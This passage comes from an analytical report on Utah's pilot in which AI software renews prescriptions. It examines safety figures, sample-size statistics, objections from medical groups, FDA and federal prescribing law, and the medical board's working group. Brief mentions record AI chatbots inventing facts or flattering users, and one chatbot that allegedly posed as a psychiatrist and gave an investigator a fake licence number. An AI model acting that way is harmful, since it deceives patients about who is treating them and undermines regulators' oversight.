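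In the May results, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, but the first two figures show that it completed only about a quarter of requests. The most likely explanation is that the two percentages are calculated from different totals. Many people who open a request probably never reach a decision, because they ask for a drug that isn't on the formulary, fail the identity check, refilled too recently or give up. If the 72% rate still held in September, 600 completed renewals would imply about 830 requests that reached a decision and nearly 1,500 that did not.

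The service was not a quick way for most people who asked to get their tablets, so the pilot's benefit to access per request is clearly smaller than the 72% figure suggests. Some may have got their tablets from a Doctronic physician instead, and turning away a doubtful request may be the correct result.

The 13 safety cases are the most informative figure from the pilot so far. If they came from renewals the AI completed, they make up at least 2.2% of those renewals. That is consistent with the May results, in which neither physician found renewal appropriate in 3% of the cases recommended for renewal. It is also compatible with Doctronic's public claims of 97% agreement and no adverse events, since the physicians should have stopped these renewals before they reached a pharmacy.

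So Phase One seems to have worked as the state said it would. The same figure is much less reassuring about Phase Three, when physicians would review only a sample of renewals. If the system issued 1,000 renewals in a month at the same error rate, two doctors would have questioned about 22 of them on safety grounds. A physician who checked a random 10% would see about two of those, after the system had issued them. Doctronic might well reduce the rate before then, but it would need new data to show this.

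### Outside review

Nearly all of this evidence came from Doctronic's reports and its own physicians. By May the AI office had started an independent review, which addresses part of Mello's complaint from March.

The review was still unfinished in the autumn. Nonalgorithmic reported in November that the state was "only now" checking the company's figures, through ten volunteer clinicians and without an official auditor. Their review is probably the third-party evaluation the office had announced, though the office may be running more than one review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported on 5 October that the state was starting new pilots in areas such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The outside evaluators in that headline may be meant only for the newer pilots.

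With fewer than 600 renewals, ten clinicians could read every file, including those that Doctronic's physicians approved, and so provide the second review that the 97% figure lacks. They could also regrade the disagreements for risk. If they see only what Doctronic recorded, however, they can check whether the company's physicians judged the files correctly, but they will not learn what happened to the patients.

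### What 250 clean renewals would prove

The signed agreement let the pilot leave Phase One after 250 patients, and the AI office later changed this to 250 renewals in each medication group. If physicians review 250 renewals and find no harmful errors, the true rate of such errors could still be about 1.2%.

If the system makes a harmful error in a fraction *p* of renewals, the chance that any one renewal is free of such errors is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 250 in a row are is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. When *p* is 1.2%, this is about 5%. A system with a higher error rate would complete 250 renewals without a harmful error less than one time in 20, so statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.2%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases, and 3 divided by 250 is 0.012, or 1.2%.

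The evidence is consistent with a harmful error rate of up to 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000 renewals, though the real rate could be far lower. But 250 cases are too few to reassure a doctor worried about rare, serious harm. If one renewal in 1,000 led to a serious bleed, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250 cases. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 renewals without such a case, five times as many as the AI had completed by September.

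The calculation also favors the system by assuming that the reviewing physician notices every harmful error. If physicians notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 2.4%. The calculation treats the 250 cases as independent, but Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. Three renewals for one healthy woman provide less evidence than three renewals for three different people. If Doctronic adjusts the software after case 150, the first 150 cases are evidence about an older version.

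Another problem is that the original threshold pooled every drug in the formulary. If ten of the first 250 patients took blood thinners and all ten renewals were made without error, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. The 240 error-free renewals of other drugs would do little to lower that figure, because a patient on an allergy tablet does not face the same danger of bleeding.

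Counting 250 renewals in each group is much better, but the groups are broad. If they follow the nine classes in the agreement, the cardiovascular group has 42 drugs, an average of about six renewals per drug. But a few popular drugs would probably account for most of the 250. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy seems to accept that drugs need separate treatment, since it proposed different checks in its May memorandum for blood thinners, corticosteroids and chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the salts in the blood.

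Pooling renewals of different drugs is reasonable for some errors. The software could misread a label or match a bottle to the wrong person with any drug, so all the renewals count as evidence about those errors. But the clinical risks that worried the medical board mostly depend on the drug.

### What agreement with a physician leaves out

The May results recorded only whether a physician thought a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. Even a very large sample of agreements would therefore not reveal cases in which the same missing information misled both the AI and the physician.

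In the same memorandum, the AI office listed facts that may be in a patient's medical record but not in pharmacy data. One was a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a patient taking a common type of antidepressant, which can trigger a manic episode in people with the disorder. Suppose a woman has taken sertraline for two years and a psychiatrist has just diagnosed her with bipolar disorder. She doesn't mention it because the system asks about her depression and she thinks of the new illness as separate. Her pharmacy history looks normal. The software recommends a renewal, the reviewing physician approves it, and the case raises the agreement rate.

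A hospital may also have told a patient to stop taking a drug whose prescription still looks active at the pharmacy. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, made the general point that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

Little is known about what happened to patients after their renewals. Doctronic's claim of no adverse events depends on somebody noticing the harm, connecting it with the renewal and reporting it. A man whose kidneys slowly get worse may do none of these, and the doctor who finds the problem may not know that a website renewed his tablets. In January the Utah Department of Commerce said the pilot aimed to show that AI could help people take their medicine, keep them out of hospital and reduce spending, but the AI office left measuring most of these outcomes to later phases. Establishing safety first makes sense, but hospital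 visits are also a measure of safety.

The pilot also lacks a comparison group. The AI office argued in its memorandum that ordinary renewals are often less careful than critics assume. A covering clinician may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist may refill many drugs in an emergency without asking the prescriber, supplying 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. The argument is strong, and the medical board has not really answered it. A system that misses some problems might still be safer than a tired doctor working through a queue, or than leaving the patient without medication.

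The office had no figures for how often ordinary renewals go wrong, and it conceded that its comparisons were imperfect. A pharmacist usually sees the patient and may remember her, while the chatbot has only her typed answers. The office also wrote that it could not yet describe the safety of AI renewals "with confidence", partly because it did not know how the people who choose the service differ from everyone else. They may be younger and healthier than most patients, which would make the results look too good, or they may lack a regular doctor to monitor their illnesses.

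A study could address much of this by following Doctronic's patients and similar patients at ordinary clinics for six months and comparing their emergency visits, missed doses and changes of treatment. With fewer than 600 renewals, it could probably detect only a large difference between the groups.

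## May to July 2026: medical organisations, legal scholars and the federal regulator

On 13 May 2026, the consumer organisation Public Citizen (2026) wrote to Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, to support the medical board's call for a suspension, which the board ratified eight days later. A national association of doctors wrote to the board in June, and a coalition of eleven organisations appealed to the country's other medical boards at the end of July. All of them thought that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgement, but they disagreed about whether Utah should stop the pilot or only keep it from moving past Phase One.

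### The case for stopping the pilot

Public Citizen urged the AI office to "defer to the professional judgment" of the medical board on medical practice and patient safety. Its signatories wrote that medical boards exist because these questions require specialised knowledge, whereas the AI office's expertise is in technology policy.

This argument leaves out the licensing division, which also signed the Doctronic agreement, so technology officials did not overrule the medical regulators on their own. Officials with power over medical licences should still have asked the clinicians appointed to advise them, so a narrower version of the argument is sound.

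Public Citizen also proposed five principles, the first of which is that every renewal should be attributable to a licensed clinician who "meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances". That would rule out Phase Three, and probably Phase Two, however well the software performed. Phase One arguably complies already, so the principle alone is a weak reason to suspend the pilot now.

The signatories answered that such reviews can become "rubber-stamp approval", because professionals often face pressure to approve what software recommends, especially when there is a lot of it. The pilot's early results don't look like that, since Doctronic's physicians questioned some of the system's recommendations and many of its referrals. But fewer than 600 renewals in nine months is not a heavy workload, and the warning would matter more if the same few doctors had to approve hundreds a day.

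Public Citizen also wants medical boards to require documentation of what the software relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded. Doctronic must log every decision point, but the agreement exempts its system from keeping a medical record for the patient. If a patient complained about a renewal, investigators might have little evidence beyond the company's own logs.

The letter also objected to terms such as "AI doctor", on the grounds that no software holds a medical licence or takes on a doctor's ethical duties. Robert Steinbrook, the physician who heads Public Citizen's health research group and signed the letter, wrote that summer in his column *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Prescribing* (2026) that Doctronic describes itself as "the world's #1 AI doctor". Patients in the Utah service must acknowledge that they are dealing with AI before they start, which limits the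 confusion, but they could still assume that an "AI doctor" has passed some sort of official test.

On 30 July, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations sent most of the same text to the Federation of State Medical Boards, the national association of medical licensing boards. They asked the federation to push its member boards to oppose AI renewal systems until regulators had reviewed them, and called for "suspending current efforts and halting future ones". The signatories included the AFT (a union with members in health care), the National Association of Social Workers, the National Health Law Program and Physicians for a National Health Program.

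The Federation could not have imposed a suspension even if it had agreed. It does not license or discipline anybody, as the lawyer Brad Sherman told a conference of regulators in August (Sherman, 2026, *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*). He introduced the Federation's work there but gave his own views. Utah's board had already asked for a halt, so the coalition's letter was more likely to influence boards in states without a pilot.

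### The case for keeping doctors in charge of it

The president of the American College of Physicians (2026) and the head of its Utah chapter wrote to the medical board on 25 June. The college has 163,000 members in internal medicine, 1,827 of them in Utah. They expressed concern about the pilot but did not ask for its suspension. They urged the board to press for strong safeguards and to oppose any move to autonomous renewals "unless and until" independently validated evidence showed that these were safe, effective and fair, with physicians still overseeing them.

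The College's position is easier to defend than the board's April letter. The College acknowledged the physicians' review in Phase One, which was the state's main reason for refusing a suspension, and focused on the later phases. It also told officials roughly what would change its mind, whereas Public Citizen's first principle would require a clinician's review even after a perfect trial.

The College's leaders also wrote that agreement rates do not "standing alone" show that a tool is safe to use without supervision. They wanted to know whether the system misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or works worse for groups that have historically had poorer care. They wanted doctors to be able to give feedback and report near misses, which are errors that someone catches before they do harm.

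Much of this evidence could be collected in Phase One, without letting the software act alone, because the system reaches its own decision before a doctor approves or stops it. Researchers could follow the patients afterwards and see what both the system and the doctor had missed. The College did not suggest how large a study should be or who should judge the results, so the state and the board could still have disagreed about when the College's condition was met.

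The American Medical Association, the largest national organisation of doctors, sided with the board on the clinical question. It warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in July. This argument against treating renewals as clerical work could support either a suspension or stricter safeguards. Some groups of physicians and pharmacists had gone further when the state announced the pilot, responding that AI "should NOT be making care decisions", as Stanford law professor Michelle Mello recorded in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

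### Missed doses and economic fears

Public Citizen conceded that clinician shortages are serious but wrote that pressure for efficiency could not justify weaker safeguards. The pilot's supporters reply that waiting for a renewal is also dangerous. According to Medical Economics, the Commerce Department says that renewals account for roughly 80% of medication activity and that delays are a major cause of missed doses. The article also quoted an estimate that patients' failure to take medicines as prescribed leads to over $100 billion a year in avoidable medical expenses nationwide.

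Those figures show that renewals are common and missed doses are expensive, but they don't measure how many doses people miss because of a late renewal. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that "friction in the system" causes about 30% of the problem. By his estimate, most missed doses have other causes. His examples of friction also included people who can't afford the drug, and a cheap renewal doesn't lower the drug's price.

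Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois, Ravi Parikh of Emory University and Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School examined this argument in the New England Journal of Medicine. According to *Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's summary of the paper, patients also stop taking drugs because of side effects, complicated schedules, cost or trouble understanding instructions, and automatic renewal alone cannot fix those problems. The blog post *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah* reproduces an extract in the pilot's favour, in which the three wrote that automated refill programmes had "meaningfully increased adherence" for drugs including those for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. But such programmes usually supply drugs that a clinician has already authorised, so their success is better evidence for the value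 of convenience than for letting software make the decision.

Mello made a better case for the pilot than the company did. She pointed out that pharmacists generally cannot renew prescriptions and that rural areas are losing clinicians. She expected cuts to Medicaid and insurance subsidies to leave more people unable to pay for a visit. Doctors already have too much work, and they aren't paid for renewals that patients request by email. Many prescriptions for chronic conditions also change little from year to year. These points show that the existing system has problems the board ignored in its letter, but they don't prove that software should take over, since a state could also let pharmacists renew more drugs.

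Easier renewals could also mean fewer check-ups. Doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems, according to the Stanford Law School summary of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. A woman who comes in about her blood-pressure tablets might leave with an overdue cancer screening booked. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen added that renewals without a defined end point could remove the conversations in which doctors take patients off drugs they no longer need. The agreement limits renewals between visits, which should help to prevent this, but it doesn't specify how many are allowed.

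Adam Meier directs health policy at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports AI and has written a template for state bills to license AI medical services. He told the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, that "whoever goes first is going to take the slings and arrows." He said resistance to medical AI comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers, including worries about jobs.

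Those interests are real. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said in the same story that he imagined each doctor managing thousands more patients once software took over routine tasks. If that happened, a health system might need fewer doctors for the same number of patients. A union with members in health care was among the organisations that wrote in July. But many doctors would gladly give up the unpaid renewals that Mello described, and Public Citizen does not represent doctors.

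Even if Meier's explanation were right about some of the critics, it would not settle much, because a doctor who worries about his income can still be correct that a patient on blood thinners may have developed an ulcer. The pilot's supporters can likewise be right despite their business interests. Doctronic wants customers, and Joe Lonsdale, who founded the Cicero Institute, also co-founded the software company Palantir. Neither Meier nor the medical board, which made its own accusation about money in April, offered evidence about the people in this dispute.

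### What the scholars wanted instead

Public Citizen cited Mello's paper in three footnotes, but her conclusions were milder than its own. She wrote that the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand" and credited the state with meaningful safeguards, including the automatic referral of complex cases. She objected to the lack of evidence, independent evaluation and clear responsibility for errors. Mello sits on the AI office's advisory group, which may make her criticism more useful to officials, though it means she is not a complete outsider. In a closing passage quoted by the Freeman Spogli Institute, she warned that if the pilot was "the proverbial camel's nose in the tent", somebody would need to control what followed.

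Gerke and her co-authors likewise warned that the pilot could lead to software that starts patients on new drugs. According to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*, they accepted that autonomous renewal might help in narrowly defined cases, but thought it inappropriate for drugs whose doses need frequent adjustment and for patients whose condition could change quickly.

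The second warning was well founded. In March, Pavelle had already told Managed Healthcare Executive that treatments for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections were low-risk prescriptions that follow a protocol. In October, a Utah company announced that the state had authorised a pilot of what ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) described as AI-powered prescriptions.

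Their account of the Doctronic pilot, at least as their university summarised it, slightly overstated the software's independence. The summary described the software as working without human oversight of individual renewals after the first 250, and omitted the physicians' checks in Phase Two.

Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania professor who had criticised Utah for launching without data on renewals, proposed a different kind of regulator. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) argued that a system such as Doctronic's is more like a human practitioner than a glucose monitor, because one model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and advise patients. Federal device rules suit tools with one narrow use, such as software that reads a particular scan, because an examiner can test them on a fixed set of tasks. He therefore wanted something closer to a medical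 licence, with proof of competence before the system starts and continued supervision afterwards.

An AI licence would need its own examinations. Bressman thought that passing a test written for doctors no longer meant much, since a model can answer the questions and still invent facts, tell users what they want to hear, or fail when a case is slightly unusual. Examiners might test a system better, without putting anybody at risk, by giving it a hundred simulated patients, some of whom forget to mention an ulcer or insist that they feel fine, and counting how often it spots the danger.

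Bressman compared Utah's approach to American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed huge differences in the quality of medical schools. States still license their own doctors, but they now rely on fairly consistent requirements that national bodies oversee. He wanted common standards and a central authority for AI too. Otherwise, he wrote, companies would choose their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator to accept them and study the results later. Utah's original agreement largely fits this description, since Doctronic proposed the measures and the contract set no passing score for any of them.

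His proposal does not clearly favour either side in Utah. It supports the medical board's view that the system should have proved itself first, but it would let software that had proved itself practise medicine, which Public Citizen's first principle forbids. It would also take years to set up, and somebody would have to supervise the existing pilots in the meantime.

### Is Doctronic's system a doctor or a device?

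American states regulate the practice of medicine, mainly by licensing people. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, including some software. When a surgeon operates with a laser, the FDA regulates the laser and the state licenses the surgeon. Doctronic's system is hard to classify because the company presents the software as doing the doctor's part.

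The STAT journalist Mario Aguilar reported in a February newsletter that Doctronic claimed its service was "the practice of medicine" and so outside the FDA's authority. Aguilar (2026) wrote that something about the announcement had not seemed right to him, and that the company's explanation "didn't seem entirely right either". According to Bressman, the state made much the same claim as Doctronic.

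The classification decides who must see evidence, and when.

| | If only state medical law applies | If the software is also a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Main regulator | The state | The state for medical practice, the FDA for the software |
| Needed before launch | A licence, or relief from the rule that requires one | Usually FDA review as well, even for a pilot |
| Effect of Utah's agreement | Removes the main legal obstacle | Leaves the federal obstacle in place |

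Most of the scholars thought the software was probably a device. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen wrote that it "should probably be considered a device", and Bressman concluded that it met the definition in the FDA's guidance. The agency's past decisions also count against Doctronic. In 2018 it cleared IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs and which Sherman's slides list as the first autonomous AI the agency cleared. If software that diagnoses by itself can be a device, it is hard to see why software that renews prescriptions by itself could not be.

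A closer and more recent comparison is UpDoc, software for managing insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Sherman says it adjusts doses and orders laboratory tests within limits set by a clinician. UpDoc covers one disease and one kind of drug, whereas Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs. Still, UpDoc automates part of prescribing, and it passed federal review in the same month that Doctronic went live in Utah without such review.

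Doctronic has a better argument during Phase One. The federal 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes from the definition of a device some software that supports a clinician's decisions, and for now a physician makes the final decision on each renewal. But the exclusion is for tools that health professionals use, and patients use Doctronic's chatbot directly. The argument gets much weaker in Phase Two, when the software acts first.

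If the software practises medicine, as the company's position implies, the case for involving the medical board is stronger, because its members advise Utah on who is fit to practise. The state relied on medical licensing to explain why the FDA had no role, then left the licensing board out of the launch. Utah law allowed this, but this inconsistency makes the complaint about consultation more persuasive.

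### What the FDA has said

In January 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency was "here to promote AI" and wanted to "get out of the way", according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*. But the FDA also issued guidance on clinical software that month, which *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on autonomous prescribing, interprets as placing autonomous agents under federal regulation. Such guidance does not bind the agency, but companies normally treat it as a good indication of what the FDA expects. Bressman wrote that by mid-April the agency had still not commented publicly on the Utah pilot.

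Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) used Doctronic as a leading example and argued that the agency's inaction left the company free to innovate for patients' benefit. That argument is reasonable for low-risk products such as fitness trackers, which the article also covered, but less convincing for heart drugs and anticoagulants.

Federal officials were unwilling to drop every requirement. In April they refused a request from Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading medical images, to exempt some AI devices in six categories from review before sale. The exemption would have applied to manufacturers that already had clearance for a related product. Aguilar (2026) wrote that some ideas evidently "go too far" even for an administration that had promised to remove barriers. It would be odd to require federal review of an experienced manufacturer's next scan-reading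 product but not of a chatbot that renews prescriptions.

Doctronic may have recognised the risk. In March, *Buzzy AI doctor startup raises funds, will meet FDA* (Aguilar, 2026), a newsletter item, reported the company's new funding and its planned meeting with the agency. By July, its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said. This was a strange answer, because the company's main legal defence depends on which regulator has authority.

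An FDA spokesperson told the same reporter that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central to its decisions. The statement about chatbots seems to conflict with the clearance of UpDoc, whose makers said in June that the product used language models to deal with patients. The agency may have regarded UpDoc as insulin software rather than a chatbot. The spokesperson did not say whether Doctronic needed clearance.

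In August the FDA published a discussion paper that considers assessing AI devices more like doctors, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The approach resembles Bressman's and could ease the choice between treating AI as a doctor and treating it as a device, because the FDA would examine the device with methods borrowed from medical training. But *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI note-taking software, points out that the agency was still only inviting comments that month. The discussion paper therefore did not change Doctronic's legal position.

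### Can Utah waive a federal prescribing rule?

Clearance as a device would not solve every federal problem. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Gerke, Parikh and Cohen explain that dispensing it otherwise counts as misbranding, which can bring civil or criminal penalties. The same requirement covers refills, which a prescriber must authorise. Gerke told her university that the plain meaning of "practitioner licensed by law" is a licensed human, "not an AI tool".

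Because the rule concerns dispensing, a pharmacist who fills an invalid renewal could face liability along with the company. Each Doctronic renewal comes with a notice that it came from an AI system, so the pharmacist could hardly claim not to have known.

Utah cannot waive this rule, because a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. The three scholars wrote that the federal law would prevail here even if Utah allowed AI to prescribe without supervision. The Doctronic agreement sets aside only state rules.

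One possible reply from the state is that federal law refers to practitioners "licensed by law", and state law normally decides who they are, so a state could try to license software. Idaho and Iowa have considered bills to do this. Utah has not licensed software. It has given permission under a temporary contract and promised not to enforce the licensing rules, which is not obviously the same as granting a licence.

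The stronger reply is that a named physician approves every renewal, either personally or through a protocol. In Phase One a licensed person authorises each renewal, which probably satisfies the federal rule. In the later phases the state would have to argue that a doctor can authorise renewals in advance by approving the instructions that the software follows. Nurses similarly renew certain drugs under a doctor's standing orders, but a nurse is licensed herself and can notice when the orders do not fit the patient. Gerke thinks a human clinician probably has to take part in the decision itself. No court appears to have ruled on whether a protocol is enough.

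A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would let AI qualify as a practitioner under certain conditions, including state approval. Bressman wrote in April that the bill had not left committee. He took it as a sign that the law was at least unsettled. That is a fair reading, though legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm what they think the law already allows.

For now, the answer depends mostly on whether the federal government chooses to enforce the rule. Gerke said that Utah's programme "might be a violation", but that the FDA had taken no action and could decide not to. The medical board cannot enforce the federal act itself. If the FDA did act, it could stop the later phases without the consent of anyone in Utah, and the waiver would be no defence.

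### Gatekeepers in other states

Other states have put different bodies in charge of this decision. By June 2026, Delaware, Kansas and Texas had also enacted sandboxes that cover AI in health care, and seven more states had bills pending, according to Sherman, who told regulators that the question in each was "who is the gatekeeper?" In Texas, the Department of Information Resources decides together with any applicable agencies, Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* explains. This is close to Utah's arrangement and leaves similar room for argument about whether a medical board counts as an applicable agency. Hooper Lundy (2026) expected that disputes like Utah's might follow in Arizona, Delaware and Texas. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would instead license autonomous AI providers and require audits, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, so a company would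 need a standing permission rather than a temporary exemption. Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence. Pennsylvania's medical board is already seeking a cease-and-desist order against Character Technologies, one of whose chatbots allegedly posed as a psychiatrist and gave an investigator a fake licence number, Law360 reported. That case is easier than Doctronic's because no state agency had given the chatbot permission.

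## June to December 2026: the board's working group and the future of the pilot

On 18 June 2026, a week before the American College of Physicians wrote to it, the Utah Medical Licensing Board met with the AI office, as it had voted to do in May. The meeting lasted about two hours and was only about AI in medicine. The agenda listed two topics for the members' own discussion: how to "best advise" the AI office, and which experts the office should engage. It had no item on suspending the Doctronic pilot, although the board had formally adopted a request for suspension four weeks earlier.

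The attendance list in the Utah Medical Board's minutes appears to show ten of the fourteen members present. They included Spencer Pierson, the only physician on the board who had not signed the April letter.

### Four requests from the AI office

Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, spoke first. The minutes of his talk match the slides that the State of Utah prepared for a discussion with the board almost topic by topic, so he very probably used them. In the slides, the office asked the board to:

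- help assess how the current pilots are performing;
- help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots;
- help evaluate four possible models for regulating medical AI in the long term;
- give its views on policy questions such as liability, unlicensed practice, payment and data privacy.

This was far more than the board had heard before the Doctronic launch, but it was a lot of work. The AI office tells its volunteer reviewers to expect 20 to 50 pages per proposal, so 40 proposals would total 800 to 2,000 pages. Board members are unpaid and usually meet only every two months. Stephen Voss, one of the physicians, asked a guest speaker how he would encourage clinicians to spend time evaluating AI's successes and failures.

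The four long-term models may matter more to the board than any one pilot, because a pilot expires and a permanent rule does not.

| Model | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Collaborative practice | AI works in collaboration with a physician, who oversees it |
| Physician licensure | The FDA evaluates the system's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the licensing division enforces standards afterwards |
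| Clinical trial framework | Developers supply evidence from structured, monitored trials |
| AI lifecycle management | Regulators watch the system throughout its use for harm to patients, bias and drift (a gradual change in performance) |

The licensure model would suit the board best, since its members already help decide whether people are fit to practise. But the slides do not specify who would decide whether a system had passed its residency, a decision the board would presumably want a part in.

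### What the guests told the board

Jonathan Olsen, the osteopathic physician who had proposed the meeting, introduced most of the outside speakers. Mark Staz of the Federation of State Medical Boards said the Federation was following Utah's pilots closely. The Federation had written guidance on AI as a tool that assists a provider, but none on AI that acts autonomously.

Staz's statement gave the board limited support. The Federation had no standard for autonomous prescribing, but it had not declared the practice unsafe. Utah was therefore preparing for Phase Three without a model from the organisation that medical boards would normally consult. Frank Meyers, also from the Federation, said the organisation hoped to produce guidelines that would help Utah and other states.

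Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association, which represents doctors in the state, said the association did not believe that AI should replace care. She later suggested starting with guidelines on what AI can do in medicine now, then slowly extending them to other areas. Utah's phased approach is also gradual, but the state started with a pilot and left general guidelines for later.

The academic guests were less interested in Doctronic itself. Tina Hernandez-Boussard of Stanford University reminded the board that the issue was bigger than one state's project. Nikhil Jaiswal, a researcher listed under McGill University, argued that regulators should consider what an AI tool could produce as well as what its maker currently sells. Mark Sendak, a physician who runs a health AI company, stressed transparency and thought the best way to address the board's concerns was for front-line clinicians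 to work with the technology themselves. He also defended the sandbox as a way to balance regulation. Sendak was already on the AI office's advisory group, so his view, though useful to the board, was not new to the state.

James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, then complained that the work had begun with "how do we do this" and skipped "should we do this". The legislature had partly answered the second question in 2024, when it allowed companies to test AI under relaxed rules. But it left the AI office and the relevant agency to decide whether software should renew prescriptions, and they made that decision for Doctronic without a public discussion. The June agenda also covered how members should advise the office, but not whether the pilots should continue.

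### How the working group came about

Early in the meeting, Olsen had suggested that the board propose a working group or another form of review. Shaun Curran, a physician assistant, thought the AI office might work with local universities and other institutions to monitor the systems closely.

Alan Smith, the chair, asked Boyd and the Commerce Department whether members were allowed to suggest setting up such a group, or a committee for peer review, jointly with the AI office. Mark Steinagel, the licensing division's director, told the members their options, but the minutes do not record them. Under the licensing statute, the board could recommend a working group to Steinagel, but it could not have given the group power over a pilot, which would require a change in the law or the agreements.

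Larry Marx, the division's licensing administrator, asked for the names of people who wanted to work with the AI office. Smith then asked whether the group should extend beyond the medical board or operate under it, and Boyd made a few suggestions. The minutes record no vote.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board listed "AI working group" as its last discussion item for 16 July. The board most likely settled the group's arrangements at that meeting, and the group was probably active by 17 September, when the corresponding agenda item was "AI Working Group Update". The board's final scheduled meeting of the year was on 19 November. It usually approves minutes at a later meeting, so approved minutes of the November meeting would not normally appear before 2027.

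Neither agenda lists the group's members, nor does the AI office's public description. The office calls it the medical board's group and mentions other licensing boards separately, which suggests that the board chose some of its own members. Marx's request for names suggests that the members volunteered.

### A hearing, but no vote

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that the working group meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals, refine clinical safeguards and put regulators in touch with specialists. For a new clinical pilot, the group comes in at the third of four steps:

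1. The AI office reviews the application and the rules that the company wants relaxed.
2. Outside clinicians and the advisory group assess the proposal.
3. The office presents it to the working group, and to any other relevant licensing board, for feedback.
4. The company revises the proposal in response to all this advice and to comments from the licensing division. Most applicants go through several rounds.

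The working group can give its views on a pilot, but the AI office and the head of the licensing division still decide whether to sign the agreement. They could sign it immediately, even if every member of the group opposed the pilot.

The hearing still has some value because it comes before the agreement, and the office says that companies must respond to the feedback. A cardiologist's objection to a heart drug could get the drug removed before any patient used the service. The members have much less influence when they object to the whole idea, as several did with Doctronic, because a company cannot fix that objection with a revision.

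The procedure also has two gaps. The AI office describes a role for the group in reviewing proposals, but not in deciding whether an existing pilot should move to its next phase. The office also does not promise to publish the group's advice or to explain why it rejected any of it. The medical board's meetings are open, but the open-meetings law probably does not cover a working group that only advises, unless a quorum of the board attends. The public could then learn that the group had reviewed a pilot but not that the group had opposed it. The state already publishes its agreements, so it could easily publish the group's advice with them.

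### How the state consulted the board on later pilots

In October the state announced three more pilots. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that they could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review. The medical board had gained a chance to be heard earlier, just as the state was extending the kind of pilot the board had asked it to suspend.

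The evidence of consultation is strongest for Nolla Health, whose system prescribes topical acne treatments. Unlike Doctronic's, it can start a patient on a new drug. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company worked with the AI office and the medical board before the launch, and practising physicians and dermatologists reviewed the design.

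The phrase "worked with" comes from an article based on the company's press release and could mean anything from one presentation to months of revisions. It does not mean that the board approved the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lists the parties as the AI office, the licensing division, and Nolla's parent company with its subsidiary.

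The pilot has several limits that clinicians might well have requested. The system may not prescribe oral drugs, treat anyone under 18 or handle severe acne, and it must turn away or escalate patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. The AI office attributes none of these limits to the board, so they are weak evidence of the board's influence.

The office says it also used the four-step review for Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor exercises for women, and it describes the same steps for clinical pilots in general. August AI will handle routine renewals, as Doctronic does. Neither the Expect Fitness pilot nor the August AI pilot had begun when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them on 8 October, so the working group had an opportunity to comment before any patient took part.

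The working group is less likely to have reviewed in advance the state's agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the agreement covers its safeguards, reporting and liability but does not mention consulting any licensing board. The working group could have reviewed it in advance only if the state approved it after June.

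### Did the board's objections change the Doctronic pilot?

According to the Utah Medical Board's minutes, Boyd told the board on 21 May about changes his office had made after members raised their concerns. This doesn't establish that the members' concerns led to the changes, because law professors and outside clinicians had also criticised the pilot by then, and the AI office could have found some of the problems itself.

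| Change | Link to the board |
|---|---|
| 250 renewals in each medication group before Phase Two, instead of 250 in total | Weak, because the figure was in circulation before the board objected |
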